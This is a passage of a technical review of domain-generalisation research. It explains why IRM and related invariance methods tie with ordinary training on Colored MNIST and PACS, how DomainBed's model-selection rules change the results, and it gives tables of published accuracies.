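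With 10% label noise and training flip rates of 0.2 and 0.25, IRMv1 lost its advantage over ERM, and the two had about the same test loss. For both methods, the network with the lowest training objective did about as well as a predictor that always outputs 0. According to the two-bit calculation, IRMv1 should have done worse than ERM. The predicted failure was clearer when Kamath and colleagues gave the network separate branches for the grayscale digit and the colour, which is closer to the two-bit model. It was generally harder to see with the logistic loss.

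### Borrowed settings

Later papers can reuse hyperparameters that were chosen with the test data. Krueger and colleagues used exactly the hyperparameters of Arjovsky and colleagues and replaced only the penalty. Their comparison included MM-REx, an alternative to V-REx, and a robust method. With two training environments, MM-REx penalises the absolute difference between the two risks, while the robust method minimises the larger risk.

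| Method | Accuracy, training environments | Accuracy, test environment |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 71.5 ± 1.0 | 68.7 ± 0.9 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| MM-REx | 72.4 ± 1.8 | 66.1 ± 1.5 |
| Robust method | 88.9 ± 0.3 | 22.3 ± 4.6 |
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |

The comparison between penalties somewhat favors IRM, because the settings were chosen for it, but V-REx did at least as well without a search of its own. The comparison with ERM is less fair, because all three invariance penalties use a schedule that had already worked in the test environment.

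The scores also don't show which definition of invariance a network satisfies. IRM's condition and the equal-risk goal of V-REx and MM-REx can select different features, as in the two-bit example with 10% noise, but both select shape on the standard dataset. Under this schedule, any penalty that discourages the use of colour should produce scores of 66% to 69%.

### The same error can have different causes

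A low score is ambiguous too. A network may fail in the reversed environment because it has discarded shape altogether, or because it still represents shape but its last layer ignores it. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, separate such cases by splitting the network into a feature extractor and a final classifier. They measure four error rates:

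1. the network's error in the training environments;
2. the lowest error in the test environments that a new final classifier could reach on the same features;
3. the error in the test environments of one new classifier fitted to the training and test environments together;
4. the network's actual error in the test environments.

The first error rate measures underfitting. The increase from the first to the second is test-set inseparability, meaning that the features do not separate the classes in the new environment. The increase from the second to the third is misalignment, meaning that the features do separate the classes there, but not with a rule that also works in training. The rest of the test error is classifier non-invariance, which a better final classifier could have avoided.

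Applying these definitions to idealised networks on the standard Colored MNIST gives the following percentages.

| Features kept | Cue used by the last layer | Underfitting | Inseparability | Misalignment | Classifier non-invariance | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | Colour | 15 | −5 | 15 | 65 | 90 |
| Colour | Colour | 15 | −5 | 80 | 0 | 90 |
| Shape | Shape | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

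The first two networks both score 10%, but replacing the last layer would fix the first, while the second would have to relearn its features. Some entries are negative because colour, once its association with the label is reversed, predicts the label better in the test environment than in training. In the last row, the method counts all the error of a network that reads shape perfectly as underfitting, although that error comes entirely from randomly flipped labels.

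Galstyan and colleagues used a different version of the dataset, in which each of five environments assigns its own random "colour", a list of 50 numbers, to each of three digits. A new environment therefore has unfamiliar colours, rather than reversing a familiar link between colour and label. Most methods had an error above 80% on the unseen environments, compared with about 67% for random guessing. Underfitting and inseparability were both close to zero, so the classes were still separable in the features, and the error came from misalignment, the final classifier, or both.

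Another test measured how well a simple classifier could identify the environment from the features. The training environments were practically indistinguishable for every method, including ERM. Unseen environments remained easy to tell apart for all but one method, so removing signs of the environment during training did not guarantee that they would be absent in a new one. The exception was a method that penalises statistical dependence between features and environment. At one penalty strength, the classifier could not tell any of the environments apart, and the method's error on unseen ones fell to 9%, the same as in training. A stronger penalty destroyed useful information and raised the training error.

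With a weaker version of that penalty, the total error stayed above 70% throughout training, but its causes changed. At first the error came from the network's failure to fit the training data. Once the network had fitted the data, the error came from the other three components. Two researchers who stopped training at different times could report similar scores for networks with quite different faults.

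On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from five hospitals, inseparability was by contrast the largest component for the better models, and features that hid the hospital were not associated with lower error. ERM trained from random weights had a test error of 28.7%. With fixed features from a network pretrained on ImageNet without labels, ERM reached 7.7%, or 7.0% without a penalty on large weights, even though the hospitals were easy to identify from those features. IRM reached 8.1% on the same features.

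Galstyan and colleagues conclude that features that hide the environment are neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation. The Camelyon17 comparison shows that a network can do well in a new hospital without hiding which hospital its images came from. But the comparison changes the network architecture and the pretraining as well as freezing the features, so the higher error cannot be attributed to hiding the hospital. Their measure also differs from IRM's criterion, which allows features to reveal the environment as long as they have the same relation to the label in every environment.

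### Checking for colour directly

The simplest direct test is to swap red and green in each image and see whether the prediction changes. A network that uses only shape gives the same answer both times, while one that uses only colour always changes its answer. The test needs no new labels, because recolouring does not change the digit.

Published accuracies alone give a lower bound on the share of predictions that recolouring would change. In Colored MNIST, colour depends only on the final label, so images whose colour agrees with the label contain the same mix of digits and labels as images whose colour disagrees. Suppose a network's accuracy is $A$ on the agreeing images and $B$ on the disagreeing ones. Swapping the colours of the agreeing images would then change its accuracy on them from $A$ to $B$, so at least $A - B$ of its predictions must change. The accuracies reported for IRM in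 2019 put $A - B$ at about 5 points, so recolouring would change at least about 5% of its predictions on agreeing images. The true share could be higher, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right partly cancel in the accuracy. For ERM, the same calculation gives a lower bound of roughly nine images in ten.

Another check is to plot accuracy against the colour flip rate. The plot is a straight line from $A$ at a rate of 0 to $B$ at a rate of 1, and a flat line means colour has no net effect on accuracy. Two flip rates determine the line in principle, and more rates mainly reduce sampling error. Krueger and colleagues plotted both accuracy and risk for V-REx at different levels of colour agreement and found that a heavier penalty produced flatter lines. The network with the lowest worst-case training risk still had a sloping line, so flattening it further meant accepting a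 higher worst-case training risk.

In the two-bit example with 10% label noise, neither check works on predicted classes alone, because recolouring never changes the class and accuracy is 90% at every flip rate. Both checks work on the raw outputs. Recolouring an image with agreeing cues lowers the IRMv1 output from 0.956 to 0.294, and a plot of loss against flip rate shows the loss rising from 0.151 at a flip rate of 0.2 to 0.382 at 0.9. The plots of Arjovsky and colleagues, which show how often the label is 1 at each output value, would also have detected the problem, since they test IRM's definition directly.

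These tests establish whether a network uses colour. To learn whether a method finds whichever feature is invariant, researchers can swap the roles of the two features. Kamath and colleagues included such a control, with colour as the stable cue and the digit as the unstable one. The two versions are equivalent in the two-bit model but not for a network, because colour is much easier to detect than shape. A method that only discourages the use of easy features would pass the standard test and fail the swapped one. In Kamath and colleagues' experiments, the predicted failure of IRMv1 was easiest to see when colour was the stable cue, so the results did depend on which feature was stable.

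### The case for keeping the test

Colored MNIST is still defensible as a minimum requirement for methods meant to remove unstable correlations. It has one spurious feature, a known ceiling and environments that identify the right answer, so if one of these methods cannot discard colour here, there is little reason to expect it to succeed with photographs. SWAD, which did best on PACS in the comparison by Yu and colleagues, is not presented as such a method, so failing on Colored MNIST would not count against using it for new drawing styles.

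A failed run is also weak evidence that a method cannot solve the problem. On a variant in which the mix of digits differed strongly between the training environments, V-REx beat chance in 23.7% of the trials in Krueger and colleagues' random hyperparameter search, and IRM in none. A researcher who had tried V-REx with a single setting would probably have concluded that it could not solve the problem. The two-bit counterexample is stronger evidence because it concerns the exact minimum of the objective, so no hyperparameter search can overturn it.

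One possible repair is to test invariance against a richer family of classifiers. Arjovsky and colleagues had already suggested this after noticing that a linear classifier could not always describe the relation between their networks' outputs and the labels. In the two-bit example, a classifier free to reassign each output value would reveal that the colour-dependent solution is not invariant. However, exact equality across environments fails in any finite sample, even for shape. Kamath and colleagues therefore propose accepting a classifier whose loss in each environment is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, but they leave open how to train a network under that condition.

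## Why does ordinary validation choose the wrong model on Colored MNIST?

Training cannot set IRM's penalty weight, so experimenters train several networks with different settings and keep one. In 2019 Arjovsky and colleagues chose by accuracy in the reversed environment. For DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three ways of choosing, two of which use only the training environments. When they chose by accuracy on held-back training images, their IRM networks scored 10.2% in the reversed environment, about the same as ERM. The same searches also produced IRM networks that averaged 58.5% there, but these were not chosen because other networks scored higher on the held-back images.

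### Three rules for choosing a model

A configuration is one complete set of hyperparameter values, such as a learning rate, a batch size and a penalty weight. Each rule gives every configuration a score and keeps the one with the highest:

1. Training-environment validation holds back part of each training environment and trains a network on the rest. The score is the network's accuracy on all the held-back images, pooled.
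2. Leave-one-environment-out validation trains one network per training environment, each time omitting that environment and using the others. The score is the average accuracy of these networks on the environments they did not see. The winning configuration is then trained again on all the training environments.
3. Oracle selection trains on the training environments and scores the network on labelled examples from the test environment.

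Training-environment validation assumes that training and test examples follow similar distributions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz cite a 2010 theoretical result that bounds a classifier's error in a new environment by its training error plus a measure of how much the environments differ. This bound is informative only when the difference is small.

Leave-one-environment-out validation allows environments to differ, but it assumes that the training and test environments are all drawn at random from one larger population. The goal is then to do well on average across that population. If the training environments vary in the same way as the population, accuracy on an omitted environment is a reasonable estimate of accuracy on a new one.

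Oracle selection needs no assumption about how the environments are related, but it needs labels from an environment that is supposed to be unseen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include it to evaluate methods that do not yet have their own selection rule, but they do not consider it a valid way to benchmark finished methods. They limit the use of test labels by scoring each configuration once, at the end of training, so the experimenter cannot stop training when test accuracy peaks.

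### Colour beats shape by ten points

Suppose the reversed environment is hidden and a search has produced only two candidates, one classifying by colour and the other by shape. The reference accuracies for these rules, which *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) also uses, give the following scores.

| Candidate | Training-environment validation | Leave-one-environment-out validation | Oracle selection | Accuracy when tested |
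|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour rule | 85% | 85% | 10% | 10% |
| Shape rule | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The leave-one-out accuracy for the colour rule is 85%, the average of two runs. A network that learns the rule in the +90% environment scores 80% in the +80% environment, and one that learns it in the +80% environment scores 90% in the +90% environment. Leaving out an environment does not expose the problem, because red usually goes with label 1 in both, and only oracle selection chooses the shape rule.

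Real networks often fall between these two extremes. Let $A$ again be a network's accuracy on images whose colour agrees with the label, and $B$ its accuracy on images whose colour disagrees. With environments of equal size, its expected validation and test accuracies are

$$\text{validation} = 0.85\,A + 0.15\,B, \qquad \text{test} = 0.10\,A + 0.90\,B.$$

Training-environment validation favours a network that relies less on colour only if it gains at least 5.7 points of $B$ for every point of $A$ it loses. Moving from the colour rule to the shape rule loses 25 points of $A$ and gains 75 points of $B$, which is only three points gained for each point lost. In the test environment, a point of $B$ counts nine times as much as a point of $A$, so the same change raises accuracy a lot.

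A larger validation set would not help. Each DomainBed environment has about 23,300 images, a fifth of them held out for validation, so two environments give about 9,300 validation images. With that many, the ten-point gap between colour and shape has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the wrong choice is already practically certain. More images would shrink the error but leave the gap at ten points. A longer search would not help either, because a new candidate that relies on shape would score lower on validation than any good colour network already found.

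The validation score estimates accuracy on new images from the training environments, as intended, and ERM maximises accuracy on the training images. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) therefore describes this kind of validation as biased towards the model that ERM would find, and makes the same objection to validating on an omitted environment that differs from the test environment. Training IRM with many values of $\lambda$ and then keeping the network with the highest validation accuracy undoes the effect of the invariance penalty.

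Validating on images from a different kind of environment could change which model is chosen. A model that uses shape beats one that uses colour on any validation set where colour agrees with the label in fewer than 75% of the images. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) took this approach in experiments with an artificially added correlation. It set aside a validation environment where the correlation was between its training and test strengths. To build such an environment, the researchers had to know which correlation would change.

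### Leaving one out of two leaves one

Leave-one-environment-out validation has a further problem on Colored MNIST, which has only three environments. Holding out one for testing and another for validation leaves only one for training, but an invariance penalty needs at least two.

V-REx penalizes the variance of the risks across training environments. Holding out one of the two environments for validation leaves a single risk, whose variance is zero. The penalty weight $\beta$ then has no effect, so a network trained with $\beta = 0.1$ has the same objective as one trained with $\beta = 100{,}000$. The validation score therefore contains no information about $\beta$, the setting the experimenter most needs to choose. The chosen value takes effect only when the experimenter retrains the network on both environments, and nobody checks the result.

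IRMv1 computes its penalty separately in each environment, so a penalty remains even when there is only one. That penalty is zero at the minimum of the ordinary risk, because rescaling the outputs there cannot lower the risk. The network that minimises the ordinary risk therefore also minimises the IRMv1 objective, whatever the value of $\lambda$. IRMv1 can rule out colour only by requiring one predictor to be optimal in several environments at once, so it cannot do so with a single environment. A strong penalty can still affect training, for example by holding the outputs near zero, but it does not favour shape over colour.

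Each of these runs, or folds, therefore amounts to ordinary training on one environment. Colour is the best predictor in all three environments. It is right 80% or 90% of the time once you know which colour goes with which label, while shape is right 75% of the time. The table compares networks that learn to predict from colour with a network that gives every image the same answer.

| Hidden environment | First fold | Second fold | Score of a network that learns well | Score of a constant answer |
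|---|---|---|---|---|
| +90% | Train on +80%, score 10% on −90% | Train on −90%, score 20% on +80% | 15% | 50% |
| +80% | Train on +90%, score 10% on −90% | Train on −90%, score 10% on +90% | 10% | 50% |
| −90% | Train on +90%, score 80% on +80% | Train on +80%, score 90% on +90% | 85% | 50% |

When the +90% or +80% environment is hidden, one of the two folds trains on the reversed environment and the other is scored on it. A network that has learned its training environment well is then wrong most of the time, and a network that has learned nothing scores 35 or 40 points higher. The rule therefore favours configurations that fit badly, such as those with a learning rate too low for the network to learn much. If the rule is also used to select among checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training), it favours those saved before the network had learned anything.

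This is especially wasteful because ERM solves both of these problems when it trains on the two environments together. Leave-one-out validation uses behaviour on half the data to reject the configurations that would solve them. When the −90% environment is hidden, nothing in the selection rule favours a model with a worse fit, so it selects one that relies on colour.

The predicted scores for ERM under this rule are therefore about 50%, 50% and 10%, an average of 36.7%.

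PACS has four environments, so each fold still trains on two, and an invariance penalty can compare them. But Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, found that rules based on omitted environments gave no consistent gain over pooled validation on PACS or several other datasets.

### How DomainBed ran the comparison

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared fourteen methods on seven datasets. (An earlier version of their paper covered nine methods and has different figures. The numbers here come from the version published in 2021.) For every method and every choice of hidden environment, they followed the same steps:

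1. Split each environment at random into a large part with 80% of the images and a small part with 20%.
2. Draw 20 configurations at random from ranges fixed in advance.
3. Train a network with each configuration on the large parts of the training environments. For leave-one-environment-out validation, also train the networks that omit one of these environments.
4. Choose one of the 20 configurations with each selection rule. Training-environment validation uses the small parts of the training environments, and oracle selection uses the small part of the hidden one.
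5. Report the chosen network's accuracy on the large part of the hidden environment.

They then repeated the whole study three times with new splits, configurations and starting weights, and reported the mean and standard error. They trained 58,000 models in total. On Colored MNIST, each method required 180 networks (three hidden environments × 20 configurations × three repetitions), plus those for the leave-one-out folds.

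The search ranges on Colored MNIST were wide for the penalties and narrow for everything else. ERM's configurations differed only in learning rate, which ranged from about 0.00003 to 0.0003, and batch size (the number of images used for each adjustment), which ranged from 8 to 512. IRM's and V-REx's configurations also differed in penalty weight, from 0.1 to 100,000, and in the length of the warm-up before the penalty took full effect, from 1 to 10,000 steps. Many of these configurations were therefore close to ERM, and others applied a heavy penalty for much of the training.

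DomainBed applied all three selection rules to the same 20 configurations. This makes it a good test of selection, because a difference between two rules cannot come from a larger search or a better implementation.

### The predictions against the results

The table gives the accuracy on each hidden environment for ERM and the two invariance penalties.

| Method | Selection rule | +90% hidden | +80% hidden | −90% hidden | Average |
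|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Training environments | 71.7 ± 0.1 | 72.9 ± 0.2 | 10.0 ± 0.1 | 51.5 |
| ERM | Leave one out | 50.0 ± 0.2 | 50.1 ± 0.2 | 10.0 ± 0.0 | 36.7 |
| ERM | Oracle | 71.8 ± 0.4 | 72.9 ± 0.1 | 28.7 ± 0.5 | 57.8 |
| IRM | Training environments | 72.5 ± 0.1 | 73.3 ± 0.5 | 10.2 ± 0.3 | 52.0 |
| IRM | Leave one out | 46.7 ± 2.4 | 51.2 ± 0.3 | 23.1 ± 10.7 | 40.3 |
| IRM | Oracle | 72.0 ± 0.1 | 72.5 ± 0.3 | 58.5 ± 3.3 | 67.7 |
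| V-REx | Training environments | 72.4 ± 0.3 | 72.9 ± 0.4 | 10.2 ± 0.0 | 51.8 |
| V-REx | Leave one out | 50.2 ± 0.4 | 50.5 ± 0.5 | 10.1 ± 0.0 | 36.9 |
| V-REx | Oracle | 72.8 ± 0.3 | 73.0 ± 0.3 | 55.2 ± 4.0 | 67.0 |

Under training-environment validation, the results match the two-candidate example. All fourteen methods scored between 9.8% and 10.5% in the reversed environment, about what the pure colour rule scores. IRM beat ERM by 0.2 points with this selection method and by 29.8 points with oracle selection. Whether IRM appears to do nothing on Colored MNIST or to work far better than ordinary training therefore depends on how the models are selected.

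Training-environment validation does no harm on the two easier splits and fails only on the one where its assumption is badly wrong. With +80% hidden, ERM scored 72.9% whether Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose its configuration with or without test labels, and with +90% hidden the difference was 0.1 points. On both of these splits, shape is the best predictor in the training data, so models that score well in validation also score well on the test environment.

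Leave-one-out validation gave ERM accuracies of 50.0%, 50.1% and 10.0%, almost exactly as predicted. The paper does not report scores for individual folds, so we can only infer that validation favored badly fitting networks. But it is hard to find another explanation for why ERM's accuracy fell by more than 20 points, to chance level, on two problems it otherwise solves.

IRM's apparently exceptional 23.1% in the reversed environment has a standard error of 10.7 points, so the three repetitions must have differed widely. Two scores of about 10% and one of about 49% would produce these figures, in which case the apparent improvement would come from a single network that did no better than guessing. Several other methods also have errors of 7 to 11 points in at least one environment under this rule, so their averages, from 33.4% to 40.7%, are a poor basis for ranking them.

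Leave-one-out validation cannot distinguish between V-REx's penalty weights, so a good weight could only have been chosen by luck. Apparently this did not happen in any of the three repetitions, and V-REx scored 10.1% in the reversed environment. A good result with V-REx probably requires a suitable combination of penalty weight, warm-up and learning rate.

Oracle selection, which uses test labels, raised ERM's accuracy in the reversed environment from 10.0% to 28.7%, though the networks still misclassified most of the images. The training objective was the same and only the learning rate and batch size could vary. The selected networks must have used colour less consistently, perhaps because they had not finished learning it or because they had started to memorise individual images.

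IRM's 58.5% accuracy is well above the 50% expected by chance, but only about a third of the way from there to the 75% ceiling. The IRM networks of 2019 got about two thirds of the way. The two experiments differ in architecture, hyperparameter search and stopping time, among other things, and these results do not show which difference matters most.

A method can also score higher under oracle selection without learning anything about shape. The feature-matching method MMD scored 50.6% in the reversed environment, with an error of 0.2 points, which is about what a network would score by giving the same answer to every image. Because a constant answer beats the colour rule by 40 points there, oracle selection will pick such a network whenever the search contains nothing better. MMD's average over the three splits rose to 63.3%, 5.5 points above ERM, which looks like progress if a table reports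 only averages.

The choice of rule matters more on Colored MNIST than on any other dataset in DomainBed. ERM's average varied by 21.1 points between the three rules, compared with 3.7 points on PACS. The likely reason, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz pointed to in the first version of the paper, is that Colored MNIST is probably the only one of the datasets where the environment changes how an image relates to its label. Validating on data from the training environments then favors models that have learned the wrong relation.

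### Why ARM does better

Under training-environment validation, ARM averaged 56.2%, and none of the other thirteen methods exceeded 52.1%. Its advantage comes from the two easier splits, where it infers the direction of the colour correlation from a batch of unlabelled images.

In the version that DomainBed includes, which Zhang, Marklund and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Risk Minimization*, describe in detail, a context network turns each of the $K$ images in a batch into a list of numbers. ARM averages these lists and hands the result to a second network along with each image:

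$$c = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_{\text{cont}}(x_k), \qquad \hat{y}_k = f_{\text{pred}}(x_k,\, c).$$

Here $f_{\text{cont}}$ is the context network, $c$ is the summary of the batch, and $f_{\text{pred}}$ is the network that makes the prediction $\hat{y}_k$. During training, all images in a batch come from the same environment. At test time, the batch consists of unlabelled images from the test environment.

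A simple context network would be enough on Colored MNIST. It could output 1 when an image's colour matches its digit group (a red 5–9 or a green 0–4) and 0 otherwise. Its average output would be about 0.70 in the +90% environment, 0.65 in the +80% environment and 0.30 in the −90% environment. The prediction network can learn to predict 1 for red images and 0 for green ones when this average is above one half, and the reverse when it is below.

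A single image would not be enough to tell which way colour correlates with digit, since even in the +90% environment 30% of the images have the "wrong" colour for their digit. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* likewise found that features of a single image do not reliably reveal a change of environment. In a batch of 64 images from the +80% environment, the majority would match that environment's correlation about 99% of the time.

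The table compares ARM with a perfect version of this strategy and with the best rule available to a method that cannot adapt.

| | +90% hidden | +80% hidden | −90% hidden | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best training rule without adaptation | 75 | 75 | 10 | 53.3 |
| Perfect use of colour in the learned direction | 90 | 80 | 10 | 60.0 |
| ARM, training-environment validation | 82.0 | 76.5 | 10.2 | 56.2 |

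On the two easier splits, ARM's accuracy is between that of the shape rule and that of perfect use of colour. When the −90% environment is hidden, both training environments have averages above 0.5, so the network never learns how to handle an average of 0.30.

The selection rules affect ARM the same way they affect ERM. In a leave-one-out fold, ARM trains on only one direction of the colour correlation and has nothing to adapt to. Its scores fall to 50.0%, 50.1% and 10.2%.

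Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark's original goal was to make a model ignore colour, and they present ARM's result as a reason to study problems where adaptation is useful. In *Context is Environment*, Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023) classify ARM separately from invariance methods because it extracts information about the environment instead of discarding it. Unlike ERM and IRM, ARM also receives a batch of unlabelled test images before it makes predictions. Its 56.2% accuracy is a real improvement, but it isn't evidence that ARM learned an invariant feature.

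### DomainBed's two recommendations

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz think that much of the confusion in the field comes from treating model selection as a detail of experimental design. In their view it requires an assumption about how the test environment relates to the training environments, just as the training objective does. If IRM assumes that some correlations will change and the selection rule assumes that none will, the combination makes little sense. They make two recommendations:

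1. Whoever proposes a method should also specify how to choose its hyperparameters.
2. Researchers who select models with data from the test environment should say so, and should state how they limited access to those data.

They also warn against comparing a method tuned by oracle selection with a baseline that was not. In their results, IRM averages 67.7% with oracle selection and ERM averages 51.5% with ordinary validation, a gap of 16.2 points. This gap is misleading because ERM also gains 6.3 points when its settings are chosen by oracle selection, which reduces IRM's advantage to 9.9 points.

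Later papers select models by different conventions. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) selects its settings with a validation set from the test environment and calls this the standard for Colored MNIST. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) uses DomainBed's search of 20 configurations and three repetitions, and selects using only validation data from the training environments. Scores obtained under these two conventions are not comparable.

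Reporting results under all three rules avoids the ambiguity. *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) does this for a method in which a subnetwork first learns the spurious feature so that the main network can avoid it. The results below are for one of the method's training strategies.

| Selection rule | +90% hidden | +80% hidden | −90% hidden | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 22.3 ± 2.9 | 51.3 ± 1.6 | 28.0 ± 6.0 | 33.8 |
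| Leave one out | 27.0 ± 5.7 | 47.5 ± 2.4 | 57.9 ± 4.7 | 44.1 |
| Oracle | 22.4 ± 5.1 | 50.8 ± 4.3 | 60.9 ± 2.6 | 44.7 |

In the reversed environment, the score more than doubles between the first rule and the third. Leave-one-out validation does nearly as well as the oracle with this method, although it fails with DomainBed's methods. One possible reason is that this method does not rely on comparing environments to identify the spurious feature, so it can still learn shape in a fold with a single training environment.

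Selection probably doesn't cause the low scores on the other two splits, since those scores hardly change between selection rules. When the reversed environment is in the training data, shape is the best predictor, so a subnetwork meant to capture the spurious feature is likely to capture shape. The main network would then have to rely on colour. In the pooled data, colour doesn't predict the label when +80% is hidden, and its correlation with the label is slightly reversed when +90% is hidden, which would explain the scores of about 50% and 22%. ERM's average of 51.5% is higher than any in the table, although the lowest score here on the reversed environment is still 18 points above ERM's.

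## Why does ordinary training tie with invariance methods on PACS and similar datasets?

When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose hyperparameters by training-environment validation in DomainBed, ERM scored 85.5% on PACS, IRM scored 83.5%, and the best of the fourteen methods scored 86.3%. Over all seven datasets, no method averaged more than one point above ERM. The most likely explanation is that on most of these datasets, the networks that do well in the training environments also do well in the unseen one, so an invariance penalty can add little.

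### Seven datasets under one protocol

Besides Colored MNIST and PACS, DomainBed contains Rotated MNIST (digits turned by up to 75 degrees), VLCS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita (wildlife photos from automatic cameras at four locations) and DomainNet (a larger collection of images of objects in several styles). The table shows accuracies under training-environment validation for six of the fourteen methods. CORAL matches the mean and covariance of the features across environments, SagNet trains a network to ignore image style, and Mixup trains on blends of images from different environments.

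| Method | Colored MNIST | Rotated MNIST | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.5 | 98.0 | 77.5 | 85.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 66.6 |
| CORAL | 51.5 | 98.0 | 78.8 | 86.2 | 68.7 | 47.6 | 41.5 | 67.5 |
| SagNet | 51.7 | 98.0 | 77.8 | 86.3 | 68.1 | 48.6 | 40.3 | 67.2 |
| Mixup | 52.1 | 98.0 | 77.4 | 84.6 | 68.1 | 47.9 | 39.2 | 66.7 |
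| V-REx | 51.8 | 97.9 | 78.3 | 84.9 | 66.4 | 46.4 | 33.6 | 65.6 |
| IRM | 52.0 | 97.7 | 78.5 | 83.5 | 64.3 | 47.6 | 33.9 | 65.4 |

CORAL has the highest average, 0.9 points above ERM, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no statistically significant improvement over ERM at the 5% level. The gap is larger on some individual datasets, such as OfficeHome, where CORAL leads by 2.2 points and each of the two scores has a standard error of 0.3.

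The two invariance penalties, IRM and V-REx, look worse in the last column, which gives averages, than they do on most of the datasets. IRM averages 1.2 points below ERM across the seven datasets, and one point of that gap comes from DomainNet, where IRM scores seven points lower. On the other six datasets, IRM averages a quarter of a point below ERM, and V-REx averages a tenth of a point above it.

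Under leave-one-environment-out validation, CORAL averages 65.0% and ERM 63.2% in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's results, although they write that no method gains more than one point over ERM under any of their three selection rules. The gap is weak evidence that CORAL is better, because part of it comes from Colored MNIST, where this rule selects networks that perform at or below chance.

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" also claims that ERM beats the best results published before DomainBed. ERM does so on average across four datasets (81.9% against 81.6%), but not on PACS alone. The paper's table compares ERM with the scores that RSC's inventors reported for their method.

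| Hidden style | ERM in DomainBed | RSC as first published |
|---|---|---|
| Art painting | 84.7 | 87.9 |
| Cartoon | 80.8 | 82.1 |
| Photo | 97.2 | 97.9 |
| Sketch | 79.3 | 83.4 |
| Average | 85.5 | 87.8 |

When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran RSC themselves, it scored 85.2% on PACS, 2.6 points below the published figure. That gap is three times the largest lead any method had over ERM on PACS in their study. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) concludes from DomainBed that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation, not better algorithms. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz more cautiously say their result does not refute earlier work, because some of these methods might still beat ERM with a stronger implementation.

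### A larger network helps more than any method

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained their ERM with two sizes of network, and with and without data augmentation, to find out why it did so well. The augmentation randomly cropped and flipped the training pictures, shifted their colours and turned some of them grey.

| ERM variant | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average of all seven |
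|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, raw images | 75.8 | 79.6 | 61.0 | 35.0 | 35.8 | 62.4 |
| ResNet-18, augmented | 75.8 | 79.1 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 35.3 | 62.8 |
| ResNet-50, raw images | 78.6 | 83.2 | 67.7 | 41.5 | 41.4 | 66.0 |
| ResNet-50, augmented | 77.5 | 85.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 66.6 |

The larger network raised the average by 3.7 points, about four times CORAL's lead. That figure understates the effect because the average includes the two MNIST datasets, which use a separate small network. On the five datasets in the table, the gain was about five points.

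Augmentation added only 0.5 points on average, but its effect varied widely across datasets. It raised accuracy on Terra Incognita by almost five points with either network and lowered it on OfficeHome by about one. On PACS it lowered accuracy by half a point with the ResNet-18 and raised it by 2.3 points with the ResNet-50. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that the ImageNet pretraining had already used augmentation, so the networks already had some of its benefit.

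Some earlier papers had used a ResNet-18, so a new method on a ResNet-50 would have beaten an old baseline on PACS by several points even if the method did not help. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that among networks pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy in a new environment depends mainly on ImageNet accuracy.

### Can a method tie with ERM by turning into it?

Most of the methods in DomainBed behave like ERM under some settings. IRM does so when $\lambda$ is close to zero. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz give this as the reason most methods can match ERM's performance.

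A tie under training-environment validation could therefore mean that the penalty doesn't help, or that validation picked a configuration in which the penalty barely affected training. On Colored MNIST, much of the tie came from selection, because IRM gained a lot under oracle selection. PACS shows no comparable gain. Under oracle selection, ERM scores 86.7%, IRM 84.5% and V-REx 87.2%, and no method exceeds 87.2%. Validation may still have favoured weak penalties on PACS, but the searches contained no configuration much better than the ones it selected.

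Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limit their claim that other methods fail to beat ERM to their own datasets, networks and search ranges, because nobody can prove it in general. They leave readers to judge whether that setting is relevant. They also don't know whether a much higher score is possible. ERM's accuracy might be close to the best anyone could achieve without seeing the hidden style, or ERM and the alternatives might all be doing equally poorly.

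### Where the selection rule matters

Oracle selection shows how much accuracy ordinary validation leaves unused. For ERM, almost all of it is on two datasets.

| Dataset | ERM, training-environment validation | ERM, oracle selection | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5 | 57.8 | 6.3 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.8 | −0.2 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 77.6 | 0.1 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 86.7 | 1.2 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 66.4 | −0.1 |
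| Terra Incognita | 46.1 | 53.0 | 6.9 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 41.3 | 0.4 |
| Average | 66.6 | 68.7 | 2.1 |

(The text of the DomainBed paper gives the average gain as 2.3 points, but the scores in its tables give 2.1.)

On Terra Incognita, which method looks better depends on the model-selection rule. IRM leads ERM by 1.5 points under training-environment validation and trails it by 2.5 under oracle selection. One plausible reason is that each camera stays in one place, so a network can learn the backgrounds of its training cameras, and validation pictures from the same cameras would not reveal this. IRM's lead is also smaller than the standard error of ERM's score under training-environment validation, which is 1.8 points.

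On the other four datasets of real images, choosing models with test labels raises accuracy by at most 1.2 points, so high accuracy in the training environments must already be a fairly good guide to accuracy in the hidden one.

### Accuracy on the line

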